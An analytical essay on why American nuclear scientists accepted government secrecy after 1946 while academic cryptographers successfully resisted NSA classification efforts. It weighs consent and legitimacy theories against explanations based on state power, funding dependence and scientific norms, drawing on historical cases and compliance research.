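# Researchers' consent to secrecy: why nuclear scientists accepted classification and cryptographers did not

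## What it means for researchers to accept secrecy

After the Second World War, the United States kept its knowledge of nuclear weapons secret by law, and most American scientists in the field came to live with that. Many of them had argued against it. According to Shapin's *Loose Talk* (2021), they considered secrecy necessary in wartime but neither proper nor practical in peacetime.

Researchers in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, did not accept classification. From the mid-1970s, university researchers published methods that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, wanted to keep secret. The agency's director sought a law like the one for nuclear secrets, but an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes the bill as "dead on arrival". The researchers had largely won the dispute by the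 end of the 1990s.

Nuclear scientists accepted restrictions of a kind that cryptographers fought off. One possible explanation is that secrecy holds only where the people bound by it think it is justified. Secrecy holds, in this sense, if the protected information stays out of unauthorized hands for as long as the authorities intended. The question is practical again. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work that could help break encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

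### What each restriction does to a researcher

Classification is a government rule that makes information secret by law and limits it to approved people. For most subjects, an official has to decide that a particular piece of information qualifies. But since 1946 nuclear weapons have had their own legal category, Restricted Data, which covers information about them from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Officials call such information "born classified". Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* the odd result that a private person could work something out and then have no right to possess it. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear work, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing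 plates, along with 3,000 copies already printed.

Before a government grants someone a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information, it checks their background. The checks can be rough and can continue after the job has begun. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a memoir of the wartime bomb laboratory, Feynman describes how Army men woke a young colleague, John Kemeny, in the middle of the night and questioned him under bright lights because they had heard that his father was a communist. People with a clearance also give up the freedom to talk about the secrets they learn. The historian Alex Wellerstein wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy without seeking a clearance, and told D'Agostino (2021) that he saw no inherent value in knowing something he couldn't share.

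Compartmentalization means telling each worker only what their task requires. At Oak Ridge, where the wartime project purified uranium, most of the staff didn't know what the uranium was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. Dissolved in water, a small fraction of the purified uranium needed for a bomb can start a lethal chain reaction. Neither the staff nor the Army officers who decided what the staff could know were aware of this. Richard Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger, and had to get a colonel's permission before telling the engineers how neutrons work.

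Prepublication review means submitting a paper to an authority before publishing it. Cryptographers faced both mandatory and voluntary review. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation approved a grant to the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that required him to withhold potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials examined them. Under a voluntary scheme, the NSA invited authors to submit manuscripts but left them free to ignore its advice. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers reviewed under the voluntary scheme by then. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

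Export control is a rule that requires a licence to send a technology, or information about it, abroad. It can reach a lecture hall inside the United States, because a foreigner in the audience might carry the information home. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that officials have applied it to academic research at open scientific meetings on American soil. In July 1977 one Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that its publications and a coming symposium might break the arms export rules. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. (A Senate committee found that the letter was a personal initiative.)

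### Five responses

All these restrictions conflict with the openness norm, the expectation among scientists that they publish their results and let others check them. A researcher can respond in five ways.

Researchers may accept a restriction because they think it is justified. This is buy-in, as distinct from obedience out of fear or self-interest, and the purest American case predates any nuclear secrecy law. In 1940 physicists in the United States held back their own papers on uranium fission because they feared a German bomb. An admiral who sat in on a government committee that April suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary, and the government would do nothing. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never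 obtained enough of it.

Resigned obedience means following a rule the researcher thinks is mistaken, for fear of prison, for the sake of a job, or because fighting it looks hopeless.

Others contest the rule openly, through courts, lobbying or protest. In 1978 George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, learned from a letter that the government had put a secrecy order on an encryption device for which the university had sought a patent. He could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he described the device to anyone but federal agents. The letter contained no justification, end date or instructions for appealing. Davida's case and a similar one in Seattle caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew the order that June.

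Some researchers publish despite warnings. On October 10, 1977, three months after Meyer's letter, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman presented cryptography papers at the symposium Meyer had warned about. He was defying a threat more than a settled law, since Stanford's lawyer had concluded that publication was legal. The lawyer had added that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail in his place.

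The last response is to pass the information secretly to a reporter or a foreign government while appearing to comply. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union extensive design information about the bomb, and the authorities did not catch him until 1950.

### Why silence proves little

Researchers who agree with secrecy and researchers who reluctantly obey it can look the same to an observer, because both stay silent. While Hellman spoke in 1977, two graduate students who had worked on the papers, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood silently on the stage. Both had at first wanted to present the papers themselves. The lawyer had warned that a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor, and they gave way after speaking with their families. Someone in the audience could have mistaken their silence for agreement with the NSA.

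Silence can even hide a spy. Feynman lived in the same dormitory as Fuchs, considered him a friend and borrowed his car, not knowing that Fuchs used it to take secrets to Santa Fe.

People's effort can reveal more about whether they accept secrecy than their obedience does. At Los Alamos, the Army had a group of young technicians run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission for Richard Feynman to explain the work, they finished nine in three months, working nights and inventing faster methods. They had obeyed the rules throughout, but they worked harder after the explanation. Feynman credits the explanation alone, but the change in supervision probably helped too, since he had just replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising.

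The best evidence that researchers accept secrecy comes from cases where nothing forced them to, such as the papers they withheld in 1940. The 1950s are harder to interpret. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine firmly opposed to nuclear secrecy, chose not to publish on the hydrogen bomb, and Wellerstein takes this as a sincere judgement that openness might feed the arms race. That seems plausible, but by then anyone who passed on Restricted Data to harm the United States or help a foreign country faced life imprisonment or death, so fear could also explain the magazine's decision.

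### A condition for keeping silent

A little arithmetic helps to keep these motives apart. It is an illustration only, as people have no common unit for prison, salary and conscience. Suppose that a researcher keeps silent when

q × S + B + L ≥ G

Here q is the chance of being caught and S is the penalty, so q × S is the expected penalty. B is the benefit of staying inside (the job, the funding and the access). L is the researcher's sense of duty to obey. G is the gain the researcher sees in disclosing, whether fame, money or a service to the public.

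Suppose a weapons physicist believes that a secret report hides a danger to the public, and values getting it into a newspaper at G = 30. Prison and a ruined career would weigh S = 200, but the chance of being caught is only 5%, so the threat counts for 10, far below 30. Salary and access, at B = 12, bring the total to 22, which is still 8 short. A felt duty of L = 10 brings it to 32, and the physicist says nothing. Without that duty, the government would have to raise the chance of catching the physicist to 9% to get the same silence. A university researcher with the same secret, the same fear of punishment and the same sense of duty, but no clearance or government money to lose, would publish, because B is zero and the total is only 20.

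A small q is quite realistic for leaks to the press. Sagar (2013) cites the legal scholar David Pozen for an indictment rate close to zero. The Justice Department told Congress in 2010 that only a fraction of reported leaks led to an investigation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FBI had identified suspects in about half of the cases it opened over the previous five years, and even then prosecution was extremely rare. Difficulty of proof is only part of the reason. Pozen, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks*, argues that powerful officials have an interest in keeping the culture permissive. These figures don't carry over neatly to scientists, because a scientist who publishes under their own name is certain to be identified. Hellman was instead uncertain about S, that is, whether a court would impose any penalty at all.

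L corresponds roughly to legitimacy, which is the belief, among people bound by a rule, that the authority has the right to make it and deserves obedience. Someone can feel this duty strongly and still think a particular rule foolish. The duty may also be conditional. Under contingent consent, people are willing to comply as long as the authority seems fair and others comply too, so one colleague's decision to publish can lower L for the rest. Overclassification, which means keeping information secret when its release would do little or no harm, could plausibly lower L as well.

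Explaining a secrecy rule ought to make researchers more willing to accept it, but the people who keep secrets often can't explain. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that a refusal feels arbitrary when the only reason given is national security, and that a proper explanation would often reveal the secret. Hellman ran into this problem before the 1977 dispute, when he tried to find out which areas of cryptography to stay away from to avoid trouble with the NSA, and the agency's staff would not say.

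Agreement with the purpose of a rule can also lower G. The physicists who withheld papers in 1940 were under no order and faced no penalty, but they saw harm in publishing where they would normally have seen a gain. Their arrangement also allowed for ordinary ambition, since journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates and the physicists could still claim to have been first. This was shrewd, because G is rarely small for a scientist with a new result. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher with a breakthrough wants people to know about it and so is never a disinterested party.

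Three views of why secrecy holds or fails differ over which of these terms matters most. The first emphasizes L, along with the belief that disclosure would do harm. The second emphasizes q, S and B, meaning the government's power to punish and its control over jobs and money. The third holds that G is so large and persistent in science, which depends on publication both for careers and for catching errors, that nothing on the other side can match it for long.

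A restriction can also fail because of people it never bound. Hellman and a student, Whitfield Diffie, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA regarded the technique as classified but acknowledged that the two had developed their ideas without access to classified material, so no sense of duty inside the agency could have stopped them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Fuchs's information may have helped, but Shapin judges that Soviet scientists were more than capable of building the bomb without espionage. Thirty years later, the American magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government obtained a preliminary injunction against it, but dropped the case once essentially the same information had appeared elsewhere.

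## The view that secrecy needs the consent of those it binds

A government can lock up documents, but much of what a weapons designer or a codebreaker knows is in their head. If the authorities can't monitor what researchers say outside work, secrecy depends on the researchers' willingness to keep it.

Researchers decide many times a week what to tell a colleague, what to leave out of a lecture, and which of a student's questions to dodge. An official who listened in would need to know the subject almost as well as the speaker to notice that a remark revealed a secret. New results are even harder to monitor, since nobody can list a discovery before it is made. In 1940 it took physicists to see that a measurement on graphite was worth hiding. A law can make such a result secret from the moment it exists, but the authorities will often learn of it only if the researcher tells them.

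Punishment works poorly in these conditions. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), writing about public health law in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, make the general point that threats have little effect on behaviour that is common and hard to observe. They also argue that surveillance can crowd out people's own reasons for following a rule, so that the authorities later need even more of it. The weapons physicist in the earlier example kept silent by a margin of 2. Extra monitoring that raised the chance of getting caught from 5% to 7% would add 4 to the expected penalty. But if the physicist resented the monitoring and the felt duty fell from 10 to 3, the total would drop from 32 to 29, just below the 30 needed for silence, and the physicist would give the report to the newspaper.

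### Weber, Tyler and Levi

The theory behind this view begins with the German sociologist Max Weber, who asked in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) why people obey commands. He thought every true relation of command involves a minimum of voluntary submission, though the motive could be anything from habit to calculated advantage. Custom, advantage and loyalty aren't a reliable basis for rule, even together, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. That belief can rest on tradition, a leader's exceptional qualities, or law. A secrecy statute relies on legal authority, under which people owe an official obedience only within the scope of the office. A researcher can therefore respect the export laws and still deny that an intelligence agency has any authority over a university lecture.

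Weber thought some regimes can do without the consent of everyone under them. People may submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative, and rulers who share interests with their staff can sometimes drop any pretence of legitimacy toward everyone else. But the relation between ruler and staff still matters a great deal, and Weber considered it unstable if it rests on material interest alone. Scientists in a weapons laboratory resemble the staff more than the subjects, so his argument probably applies best to them.

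Unlike Weber, the psychologist Tom Tyler offered measurements, in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). According to Hamilton's 1991 review of the book, *Understanding Legal Compliance*, Tyler interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, for about 25 minutes each. A year later he interviewed a random 804 of them again. This design, a panel study, lets a researcher see how the same person's views change after, say, a dispute with the police. But only 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second had had contact with the police or courts in which they had something at stake.

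Tyler later wrote in *Obeying the Law in America* that personal morality, meaning whether people thought the forbidden act wrong, had the strongest influence on compliance. Legitimacy came second, and the perceived risk of punishment came last. Most people think that murder is wrong as well as illegal, so their morality supports the law. But a scientist who holds strongly to the openness norm may think it wrong to withhold a result, and then the strongest influence in Tyler's study would work against a secrecy rule.

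The political scientist Margaret Levi studied a much heavier demand, military service. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) looks back on her research into why young men in six countries did or didn't volunteer for twentieth-century wars. In Canada, English speakers volunteered in high numbers and French speakers resisted. The French speakers felt that the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they feared that officers would give orders only in English, which some of them didn't speak. They also believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded.

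Levi developed the idea of contingent consent from such cases. *The Contingencies of Consent* (Levi 1997) gives two main reasons why people withdraw consent: they believe that the government has betrayed them or is pursuing immoral policies, or they discover that others aren't doing their share. The second kind of resentment spread through Canada after the government imposed conscription in 1917. *Giving and Refusing Consent*, another chapter of the same book, describes how evasion and desertion by French speakers infuriated English speakers.

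Levi's account of consent leaves a role for punishment. In her 2019 essay, people who find a government both untrustworthy and illegitimate comply only under coercion. People who merely find it trustworthy comply if they expect it to make free-riders comply too. Only those who find it both trustworthy and legitimate comply without either coercion or that assurance. Levi admits that testing this directly would be extremely hard. If researchers are in the middle group, prosecuting someone who leaks both frightens the rest and reassures those who set back their careers by keeping quiet that they weren't foolish to do so.

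The dockworkers' unions that Levi studied with John Ahlquist are perhaps a closer parallel to a small profession. Dockworkers risked their pay, jobs and even jail by refusing to load ships in protest at Japan's invasion of Manchuria in the 1930s and South African apartheid in the 1980s. Unions were more likely to get such sacrifices from their members if they had accountable leaders and direct votes. Not everyone agreed with the decisions, but after open debate virtually everyone went along with them.

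### What fair treatment would mean for a secrecy rule

Tyler also interviewed people who had appeared in Chicago's traffic court, where judges commonly dismissed a minor case if the driver turned up in person. These drivers paid no fine and had no record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a ruling. They had not received what psychologists call procedural fairness, which psychologists usually divide into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Tyler was writing about police and courts, but each part has a fairly natural equivalent in a secrecy rule.

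| Part of fairness | What people want | Possible feature of a secrecy rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice | A chance to give their side before the decision | Seats for working researchers on the review body, and a hearing for the author |
| Neutrality | Decisions that follow the facts and consistent rules | Published criteria, and an appeal to someone outside the agency that wants the secret |
| Respect | Dignity, and acknowledgement of their rights | A prompt written answer that explains how to appeal |
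| Trustworthy motives | Honesty, and attention to their needs | Stated reasons, and an end date unless the agency justifies an extension |

The secrecy order that George Davida received in 1978 had almost none of these features. The voluntary review of cryptography papers at least left authors free to ignore the NSA's advice, and nuclear scientists gained some say through their seats on declassification committees.

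Stated reasons are probably the hardest feature to provide without revealing the secret. A partial solution is to put researchers with security clearances on the review body. They can read the classified reasons and tell their colleagues whether the reasons are sound, without repeating them. But this works only while their colleagues still see them as fellow scientists and not as the agency's people.

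### How good the evidence is

Researchers have tested Tyler's ideas many times since 1990. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies covering about 112,000 people. They looked at correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one:

| Relation | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
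| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.225 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.064 |
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The right-hand column is better evidence of what comes first, but each row is based on only seven or eight samples. Correcting for missing studies lowers the column's figure for legitimacy and compliance to 0.19.

The association is consistent but small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so 0.14 corresponds to about 2% and 0.225 to about 5%. Tyler argues that deterrence has little influence, citing a review in which the perceived chance of getting caught explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. By that standard, legitimacy has little influence either. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different studies of different behaviour,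 but it is hard to read them as clear evidence that consent influences behaviour more than fear does.

The correlation between legitimacy and compliance also varies by country. In the European Social Survey samples that Walters and Bolger included, it ranged from about zero in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain. Hamilton had suspected that Tyler's model might hold only in stable modern democracies. These figures give that idea uneven support at best, since Finland's correlation was 0.04, the same as Russia's.

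Most of this evidence is correlational, and the main dispute is about cause. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, find a lack of evidence that policies of fairer treatment lead people to see the authorities as more legitimate and then to obey the law more. Causation could also run the other way, since people who obey the law anyway may find the police fairer. Trinkner and colleagues (2019) set out to test this objection. Nagin and Telep think that beliefs about legitimacy build up over a lifetime from history, culture, community and family, rather than from a few encounters with officials. If they are right, an agency that has lost a profession's trust can't expect to win it back quickly by adding a seat to a committee.

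Defenders of the theory reply with experiments. In a thesis that draws on a Scottish police trial and several randomized experiments, Posch concludes that the causal evidence supports a central role for procedural fairness. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarizes a review of police programmes with at least one element of fairness. Across eight evaluations, people who dealt with the police under these programmes had 1.62 times the odds of reporting compliance and cooperation. The estimate for legitimacy was 1.58, from seven evaluations, but could have been due to chance.

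Telep later worked on one of the more ambitious tests, *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022). The study took 40 high-crime street segments in each of three American cities and randomly assigned half to officers with 40 hours of training in fair treatment, and half to officers who focused only on reducing crime. Observers who didn't know which officers had the training scored the trained group as fairer, by about 0.39 standard deviations. The trained officers also made fewer arrests, and their approach reduced crime. This is good evidence that fairness training can reduce crime, but not necessarily that it does so by making people feel a duty to obey, because the trained officers may have policed differently in other ways too.

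### From traffic laws to scientific secrets

These studies mostly concern offences such as speeding, shoplifting and cheating on taxes, where even a modest rise in compliance is useful. A secret, however, can be lost through a single disclosure. Suppose that 1,000 people know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that it survives the year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Halving each person's chance of disclosing raises this to 61%. Reaching 90% would require cutting the chance per person to about one in 9,500, and the correlations above give no reason to think that fairer rules could achieve that on their own. Limiting the secret to 100 people would reach 90% without changing anyone's attitude, which is a strong argument for compartmentalization.

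But experts know one another and don't act independently. Under contingent consent, one open refusal can make the next more likely. Experts may also have a strong identity as a group. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) found that social identity is an important source of legitimacy and that the link between fairness and legitimacy varies across groups. An average for the general public may therefore be too high or too low for a few hundred cryptographers.

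Whether researchers accept a secrecy rule also depends on what it forbids. Tyler and Mentovich observe that a law's legitimacy is most open to dispute when it restricts something that people don't think is inherently wrong and may benefit from. Publishing a discovery fits that description. They use smoking to show how such a law can gain acceptance. The case for a ban became more compelling once people recognized that smoke harmed others in the room. The equivalent for a secrecy rule is a threat that researchers themselves believe in, such as the prospect of a German atomic bomb in 1940.

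### What the view predicts

This view predicts that secrecy will hold where researchers believe in the threat, trust the authority and help make the rules. Where all three conditions are missing, it predicts that researchers will contest the restriction or break it. Their choice probably depends on their options. Researchers with access to courts and journals can fight openly, while those without it may leak or quietly work less hard. The view also predicts that acceptance can weaken if the threat fades, or if the government breaks its promises or fails to act against people who ignore the rules.

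The clearest evidence against the view would be a restriction that researchers obeyed for decades even though they doubted the threat, distrusted the authority and had no say in the rules. A leak from a group that accepted its restrictions would be much weaker evidence, because a single dissenter among a thousand can cause a leak.

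## The view that secrecy rests on power, jobs and control of resources

Most scientists in a weapons laboratory may well approve of its secrecy. If the consent view is right, their approval is a large part of why they keep quiet. But it could also be a result of their dependence on the state, which owns the equipment, pays the salaries and can end a career. Scientists may talk themselves into accepting rules they can't change, and those who can't accept them may go elsewhere. On this rival view, secrecy would hold about as well if nobody approved of it.

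On this view, the expected penalty and the benefit of staying inside matter most in the earlier inequality. The weapons physicist in that example kept silent only because of a sense of duty. But if nobody outside the government could use the physicist's skills, the job might be worth 20 instead of 12, and the physicist would keep silent even without a sense of duty.

### Who paid for American physics

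The historian Paul Forman made the best-known case for physicists' dependence on the military in a 1987 article, *Behind Quantum Electronics*. Kaiser (2020) presents Forman's figures in *Cold War Classroom*, a lecture on postwar physics. The American budget for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, 96% of the money for academic physics came from defence-related agencies, including the nominally civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The defence share had risen to 98% by 1954, although the National Science Foundation, a fully civilian funder, had begun in 1950.

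Forman concluded that the money had changed physics. Physicists, he wrote, "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while serving the purposes of their military patrons. If they could deceive themselves about why they studied a subject, they could presumably do the same about why they accepted secrecy, though Forman's figures don't show this because they cover basic research and not secret work.

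Other historians interpret the same funding differently. In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles writes that physics flourished and diversified under defence patronage, with growth in high-energy particle physics as well as in electronics with obvious military uses. Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, grants that Forman has a point and that most military money came with conditions. But she objects that tracing the money can't explain why officials thought pure science would help to win the Cold War.

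Kaiser calls Forman's analysis "dollar determinism" and offers a case where a simple explanation based on money fails. After the war, American courses in quantum mechanics largely dropped philosophical questions about what the theory means. Kaiser found no correlation between how a department taught the subject and where its students got jobs, which counts against the idea that courses changed because employers wanted people who could calculate. Class size was a better explanation. In the mid-1950s, courses that dwelt on philosophical questions averaged 13 students and devoted about 13% of their material to them, while more practical courses averaged 39 students and devoted under 3%. Defence money probably still mattered indirectly, since it helped to fill the classrooms.

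Military funding gave the physicist Robert Dicke's gravity group considerable freedom, but that freedom was fragile. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) reports that the group often began a new line of research before telling the funding agencies. In 1970 the Mansfield Amendment barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent military function, and the group published its last paper acknowledging Navy support in 1972. Forman's critics have a good case that patrons didn't dictate what physicists thought, but patrons could still withdraw their funding.

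### From dependence to silence

An employer has the most power over people who can't sell their skills to anyone else, and only the government can lawfully employ someone to design nuclear weapons. According to Kaiser, three-quarters of the physicists who finished doctorates with Atomic Energy Commission support in 1953 took jobs with the commission. Physicists as a whole had more choice. That year, for the first time, industry hired more new physics PhDs than universities did.

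The government needed physicists too. *Research and National Security* (White, 1950) describes a constant need for scientists to fill government posts. In 1948 the commission's scientific advisers said one large particle accelerator would be enough, but the commission built two to protect physicists' morale. That looks more like an effort to win physicists over than to control them. The physicists' bargaining position later collapsed. The American Institute of Physics's placement registries had 514 jobs for 449 applicants in 1963 and 53 jobs for 1,053 applicants in 1971.

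Clearances let the government control careers in private companies as well. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, was vice president of a firm that made goods for the armed services. The government revoked his clearance, and the firm discharged him because his job required access to classified information. When the Supreme Court ruled in Greene's favour in 1959, Chief Justice Warren wrote that Greene could not find other work as an aeronautical engineer and that the field was for practical purposes closed to him.

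Senior scientists could lose influence as well as income. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, took care not to endanger his access to power, according to The New York Review of Books. He didn't contest attacks on other scientists' political reliability, and he told security officials which physicists might be a danger.

Prosecution is rare, as the figures on leaks to the press suggest, but a government can frighten people without a trial. Physics World's *atomic secrets and the red scare* describes loyalty oaths, FBI investigations, clearance hearings and visa refusals for American scientists who wanted to travel. Kaiser counts more than a dozen cases against theoretical physicists between 1948 and 1954, all connected to Oppenheimer. A physicist who watched a colleague go through this had reason to be careful even if a conviction was unlikely.

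Self-selection can produce a laboratory staff that approves of secrecy without changing anyone's opinion. A physicist writing in Inference recalls being offered a summer job at Los Alamos that required a clearance. The laboratory had an almost mystical appeal for the physicist, then a young PhD. Someone who hated secrecy might have turned the job down, and some who accepted would later have left.

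A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of 1,000 young physicists approve of secrecy, and that 60% of the supporters but only 20% of the doubters take secret work at a laboratory. The laboratory starts with 300 supporters and 100 doubters. If 5% of the supporters and 15% of the doubters leave each year, about 180 supporters and 20 doubters remain after ten years. About 90% of those remaining would approve of secrecy, although the original 1,000 were evenly split.

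Some critics stay in government. *Containing science* contrasts Hans Bethe and Jerome Wiesner, who tried to restrain the arms race from within, with Linus Pauling and Carl Sagan, who appealed to the public against nuclear weapons.

### Coming to approve

Psychologists have some evidence that people also change their minds to fit a restriction. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Students who also read that the government would definitely lower the limits liked the idea more than those who read only the experts' view. Students who read that the change would probably happen but still needed a vote liked it less. Both effects came from students who drove often. A second experiment, which asked 258 Americans about a ban on using phones while driving, had similar results. Even a small chance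 that the ban would fail turned people against it.

This fits the contrast between the two fields quite well. Nuclear scientists after 1946 lived under a law already in force, while cryptographers faced only Meyer's warning letter and, later, a bill that never passed. But the experiments measured immediate opinions about traffic rules, which are very different from responses to decades of scientific secrecy.

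Dependence may also make an authority seem more legitimate. Van der Toorn's *The legitimation of inequality* summarizes research co-authored by Tom Tyler, whose Chicago surveys support the consent view. Its five studies found that people who depended more on an authority saw it as more legitimate, apart from any effect of fair treatment. *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) found that, in a national sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor as more legitimate. If the same is true of scientists, the felt duty in the inequality comes partly from the job, and a government gets some of that duty just by providing the job.

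The finding may not hold in other settings. Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to judge a government's response to an imaginary flood. Students who read that they depended on the government's help saw it as less legitimate. Fair procedures and fair distribution made it seem more legitimate, as the consent view would predict.

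Habit also played a part. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that national security had taken up a high proportion of American physicists' working hours for fifteen years. A physicist who started work in 1941 had therefore never known the profession without it, and may have seen locking a safe at night as an ordinary part of the job.

Psychologists once commonly explained such changes by saying that people who freely act against their opinions feel uncomfortable and adjust the opinions to match. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote essays against their own views. Stressing that the essay was voluntary made no significant difference to their attitudes afterwards. However, participants who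 argued against their own views had different attitudes afterwards from those who wrote about something neutral. Arguing for a position may therefore shift opinion a little, but probably not because of discomfort at having freely acted against one's views.

### Reactors and paper

The two fields needed very different things from the government. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, under government control. Until 1964 the government owned even the material that licensed private facilities used or produced, according to notes on the statute at CustomsMobile. A university cryptographer could work with paper, a computer and a salary, and a programmer could work without a university.

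| | Weapons physicist | University cryptographer | Independent programmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | Reactors, fissile material, test sites | Paper and a computer | A computer |
| Income | A federal laboratory or contractor | A university, sometimes with a federal grant | Almost any employer |
| People who can check the work | Mostly colleagues with clearances | Any expert who reads the paper | Anyone who can read the code |
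| Main cost of publishing | Job, clearance and possible prison | Legal risk and perhaps a grant | Legal risk |

Once the internet was widely available, a programmer could also send working software around the world at almost no cost. Officials who wanted to stop this had little they could withhold, and cryptographers could work for companies that wanted encryption instead of for the government. The government did have some power over university researchers through grants, as the conditions on Leonard Adleman's grant show.

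The contrast is weaker for ideas than for finished weapons. Neither Bethe's *Scientific American* article nor the article on the hydrogen bomb that *The Progressive* planned to print required access to a reactor or plutonium. Control of materials can stop outsiders from building and testing a bomb, but it does much less to stop them from working out how one might function. If the power view is right, secrecy in theoretical physics must depend more on jobs, clearances and fear.

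### Equal dependence, different behaviour

Dependence on a patron can't be the whole explanation. In the 1980s President Reagan promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Hamblin (2016), in *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military*, reports the historian Sarah Bridger's argument that many scientists balked because the plan undermined deterrence. They had justified their weapons work to themselves as a way to keep the Cold War from becoming open war. The government paid for both kinds of work, so its money alone can't explain why scientists accepted one and resisted the other. However, this evidence concerns their willingness to do the work rather than to keep it secret, since a scientist can turn down a project without revealing any secrets.

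Scientists can also accept military support without approving of it. The physicist Keith Brueckner consulted on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos and used its computers for his own basic research. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), he also lectured on the harm that massive military support was doing to science, and later hosted an anti-war fundraiser.

Defenders of the power view can reply that these people weren't equally dependent. A professor who consults in the summer can give up the consulting and still have a salary, unlike a bomb designer with no other employer. Even people working on the same papers can differ in this way. Martin Hellman, who had tenure, spoke at the 1977 symposium, while the two students, who had more to lose, stood silent.

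The reply is plausible but easy to abuse, because anyone can decide afterwards that a dissenter must have had somewhere else to go. A fair test would measure tenure, sources of income and the number of other possible employers before the dispute starts. Klaus Fuchs is still hard to explain this way, since he worked at the same laboratory as thousands of people who kept its secrets, and better job prospects don't explain why he spied.

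### Where the two views disagree

The power view predicts that secrecy will hold even where researchers dislike it, if they have nowhere else to work and the state controls what they need. The consent view predicts disputes, leaks or poor work under the same conditions. Soviet weapons science is an obvious place to test these predictions, since the state controlled nearly every scientific job.

If secrecy rests on power, it should also fail where capable outsiders can do the same work, even if the insiders strongly support it. American physicists willingly withheld their measurement of graphite in 1940, but their silence would have been useless if German scientists had got the same measurement right.

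Timing could help separate the two explanations. If dependence keeps people silent, dissent should grow soon after other jobs become available, even if opinions about the threat stay the same. Retired scientists offer a similar test because they no longer have a job to lose, although they can still go to prison for revealing secrets. If they criticize the rules much more freely than they did at work, without having learned anything new, their earlier approval was probably weak evidence of consent.

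## The view that secrecy conflicts with science itself

Fair procedures and good salaries may not persuade researchers to accept secrecy if it damages the research itself. Scientists find mistakes by reading one another's papers, and outsiders trust science partly because its results have survived that scrutiny. Some people therefore argue that science and secrecy can't coexist for long. They believe scientists have a duty to share results with their colleagues, and they expect a field that doesn't to accumulate errors and lose good people.

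### Merton's norms

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of this duty in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He thought modern science had four norms. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it, and "communism" means that they treat findings as common property. Disinterestedness means that they answer to their peers instead of exploiting their authority for private ends, and organized skepticism means that they hold back judgement until they have examined the evidence.

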